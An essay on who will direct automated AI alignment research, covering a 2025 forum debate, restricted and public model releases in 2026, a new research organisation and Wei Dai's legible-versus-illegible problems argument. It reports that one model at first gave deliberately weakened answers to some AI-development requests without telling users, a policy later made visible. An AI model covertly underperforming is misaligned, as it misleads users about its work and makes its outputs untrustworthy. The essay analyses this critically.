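If nobody assigns a capable AI system to a problem, a theorist's work preparing it is wasted. In 2025, readers of the post by Vladimir_Nesov argued about who would choose the problems, and disagreed mainly about whether outside researchers could get good enough models.

Nikola Jurkovic expected the leaders of AI companies to choose the problems themselves or let their AI agents choose. Theorists would therefore need credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would make AI safer. Jurkovic thought that without these, the agents would probably never pursue the research, but saw some hope that they would recognise the value of an unpopular idea themselves and persuade the leaders to pay for it. Jurkovic also expected a period when agents could carry out research well but manage it badly, so companies would hire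 experts to supervise them. Those jobs would tend to go to people with recognised credentials or good relations with the companies.

John Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company had much of a lead and none kept its best models private for long. If even one company kept selling access, outsiders could use nearly the best models to work on anything they liked. He concluded that theorists should learn to use automated researchers well instead of trying to win over executives.

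Lucas Teixeira objected that AI companies own the computing power. Once AI automates research, they might use more of that power for their own projects than they sell, and outsiders couldn't keep up. Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of computing power, and that it makes economic sense for developers to sell models to people who specialise in using them. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back.

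Thane Ruthenis thought the companies might all stop selling their models at about the same point. A model that was very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and one that could easily run a business might earn its developer more if kept in-house. A milder possibility was that companies would sell only to large, vetted customers.

Ruthenis added that a short delay could matter a lot if progress sped up. GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2. If AI advanced 16 times as fast as it did then, a 90-day delay would be equivalent to the gap between those two models. Ruthenis hoped that some company friendly to alignment researchers would get early access from a developer such as Anthropic and share it with people it trusted.

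### What outsiders could use in 2026

Ruthenis was right about what would make a company restrict access to a model. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. But about two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards pass most requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a theorist working on definitions of agency would presumably rarely trigger them.

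OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to give the model to a select group of customers before making it broadly available. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2, another public model, at a lower price. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and only vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use it.

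Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview for its partners, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the public price of that model:

| Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Selected partners | $25 | $125 |
| Fable 5 (June) | Anyone | $10 | $50 |
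| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Selected customers, then anyone | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Anyone | $8 | $40 |

Not counting the cost of input, a theorist with $10,000 could have Fable 5.2 write up to 250 million tokens, enough for many attempts at one lemma. That budget is also about five times the token cost that OpenAI gave for finding its ten August results. But at Fable 5.2's price, the tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Millennium problems would cost $5.2 million. So Teixeira's worry about computing power applies to very large searches, but much less to a precise question about natural latents.

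Wentworth's prediction about access and his advice have both held up fairly well. David Lorell used AI to prove their conjecture without needing any company's leaders to take an interest in natural latents.

### Interruptions and hidden limits

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

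More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos first, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The public had to wait until July 1 for Fable 5, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave a new model only a limited release on the same day that Mythos came back for some US companies.

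Nobody in the 2025 exchange had discussed a government withdrawing a model that was already on sale. Researchers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors, so the three weeks probably did little harm to alignment theory. A similar order could do much more damage if it covered every leading model, or if AI were advancing 16 times as fast. Such an order would also be a particular problem for research groups that work across several countries.

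Fable 5 had another limit, on help with certain kinds of advanced AI development. At first, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling users. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes Anthropic's examples, which included building training infrastructure and designing AI chips. The limit didn't target alignment theory, and Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic.

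Even so, hidden limits are a serious problem for anyone testing what AI can do with a research question, because a poor answer could mean that the question is too hard, the notes are bad, or the developer has weakened the model. Critics also objected to unequal access. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

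Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the limit visible. It said it had hidden the limit because visible safeguards take longer to get right, since users can probe them. Flagged requests now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

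### What the companies do with their own models

Companies still keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased model better than Mythos 5. Many of the year's mathematical results also came from internal models. At the rate METR measured, a model three months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

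Company staff decide what these models work on, so Jurkovic's advice applies to them. The safety plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all rely on automated alignment researchers. Anthropic has published the most detailed experiments, for which its staff chose problems with a score. OpenAI's best-known results from 2026 are in mathematics, though one of its internal models refuted a conjecture closely related to ARC's work on estimators. Google DeepMind's work on Erdős's questions gives little indication of how it would divide automated work between alignment theory and experiments.

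None of the three seems to have published how much of its automated research goes to foundational theory. Resolution believes most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them empirical. It competes with those companies for staff, so it has a reason to emphasize how it differs from them, but Anthropic's choice of problems fits Resolution's description. The ARC result shows that a company's internal model can still be useful to outside theorists. But ARC had a precise conjecture and a good reputation, and a newcomer with a vague question about agency might not get the same help.

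### Resolution's answer

Resolution tries to avoid depending on the companies' choices. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. The organisation aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many in Berkeley and others in places such as London and Melbourne.

The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have made it easier to get models and see how developers train them. They stayed independent partly because, if they found only obstacles, they could warn people more loudly from outside. They also worried that at a company they would gradually end up doing the same urgent empirical work as everyone else.

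The founders wanted a large organisation because automated research needs a lot of tokens, and because companies may share their best models only with groups that have good security. Several research teams can split the cost of that security. This resembles the arrangement Ruthenis had hoped for, except that Resolution is a nonprofit and its announcements don't mention guaranteed early access. The founders warn that a company might be unable to share a model if others also help decide who gets access, and the US order showed how that could happen.

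Another reason was speed, because separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would get only six rounds if superintelligence arrives in three years. The founders expect theories to fill gaps in one another, for example when learning theory shows which equilibria a debate method can reach. They also want to use theory and experiments to find mistakes in each other. Research directors will have substantial freedom to choose their own problems and staff, and will report to Geoffrey Irving.

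Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution will get $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to others. Resolution plans to buy tokens and run small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. At Fable 5.2's price, $52 million would pay for 1.3 trillion output tokens, ten times as many as OpenAI's agents produced on the Millennium problems.

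So theorists no longer have to persuade an AI company to get a large amount of AI labour, but they still have to persuade a funder or a research director. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and a handful of research directors will decide how to use most of the money. Jurkovic's point about credibility therefore applies more broadly than he put it. Irving and Murfet already had strong reputations, and an unknown theorist with an equally good idea would probably have found it much harder to raise $160 million.

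Resolution may make this worse for newcomers. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and it acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers who could have founded other groups may reduce newcomers' opportunities. It hopes that sister organisations will help, and it may give out more grants later.

### The agent foundations team's doubts

AI companies seem least likely to choose research like agent foundations, so its place at Resolution is a good test of this alternative. The team consists of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. It continues the tradition of MIRI's former team, with projects on how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. The team intends to hire interns and junior researchers later, which differs from the launch plan of Resolution's founders.

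Gillen says it isn't clear how much AI will help the team, but that it is worth trying. Resolution's founders make a much stronger claim for automation in general. Gillen's caution seems reasonable, because the team's projects still need definitions.

Gillen also worried that a group trying to automate alignment research might improve AI's general abilities and so leave less time to make it safe. For instance, a better way of organising agents to prove theorems about agency might work just as well for designing the next model. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of abilities that models already have. The team joined on that basis, but doesn't want people to take its joining as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

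Gillen thinks delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research. Joining Resolution is consistent with this view, since a delay would also give foundational work more time. Gillen is among the people best placed to direct AI on these questions, but doesn't assume that directing it well will be enough.

### Legible and illegible problems

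Company leaders and funders can only choose problems they recognise. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI system, or allow its release, until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may let a release go ahead before it is solved. Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons.

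Dai argues that solving legible problems can be harmful because it brings forward the release of an AI system and leaves less time to solve illegible problems. Suppose a company will release a superintelligent system as soon as a legible problem is solved, which takes six years. Meanwhile, people need five years to solve an illegible problem, so they finish before the release. If automated researchers cut the work on the legible problem to two years but can't speed up work on the illegible one, the company will release the system three years before the illegible problem is solved.

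If somebody makes the illegible problem legible instead, the company waits the full five years. Dai therefore thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. The argument applies especially to automated research because AI has so far progressed fastest on problems with clear tests, which are also easier to explain to a company.

Dai's argument assumes that leaders will delay releasing a system until its legible problems are solved. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok model called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will release a system whatever problems remain, solving the legible ones doesn't make the release happen sooner, and may well prevent some harm. In reply to a similar objection, Dai said the argument could be about whichever problems would delay a release.

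The same sceptical commenter suggested that legible problems might usually be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce researchers to work on problems that people had neglected for good reason. Another commenter noted that legibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to get people to understand it. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in his earlier defence of work on current models. As Dai summarises it, researchers may have to solve a more legible problem first to learn how to solve a less legible one.

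### Explaining a problem or replacing it

Jurkovic and Dai both want theorists to explain their problems better, but Jurkovic would count it a success if a company put AI agents to work on the problem, while Dai wants leaders to hold back a system until someone solves it. A company could easily do the first without the second, because running some agents on a question about correctability costs little and delaying a product costs a lot.

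Theorists can also get a problem accepted by changing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 2% chance of working on a hard question about what makes an agent correctable. It has a 40% chance of working on a simpler version, which asks for a higher score on a shutdown test, but solving that version would be only a tenth as useful. The simpler version is still the better choice, because 40% of a tenth is 4%, which is more than 2%. Explaining the original question more clearly would be better still if it raised the chance of the company working on it to 6%.

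The numbers for the simpler version would be worse if solving it convinced the company that its systems were correctable, because the work could then do harm even though the research was sound. A theorist who proposes such a version should therefore say which part of the original problem it leaves out, and keep both versions in the record.

Resolution's founders expect some deep ideas from agent foundations to be useful in a more practical form, combined with existing methods for training language models. But Gillen warns that without curiosity, people can easily drift away from the confusions they ultimately have to resolve. Doing both practical and curiosity-driven work in one organisation could help, as long as the practical work doesn't use all the tokens.

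Dai has tried for years to make many problems legible, and admits in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* to feeling somewhat hopeless about getting them all across. One remaining hope is that future AI advisers will understand them, much as Jurkovic hoped that AI agents might recognise neglected research. Dai thinks this depends on how good AI becomes at philosophy, which few people are working to improve. If leaders let AI advisers decide which problems matter, they will rely on AI's judgment in the way Vladimir_Nesov hoped early human research would help them avoid.
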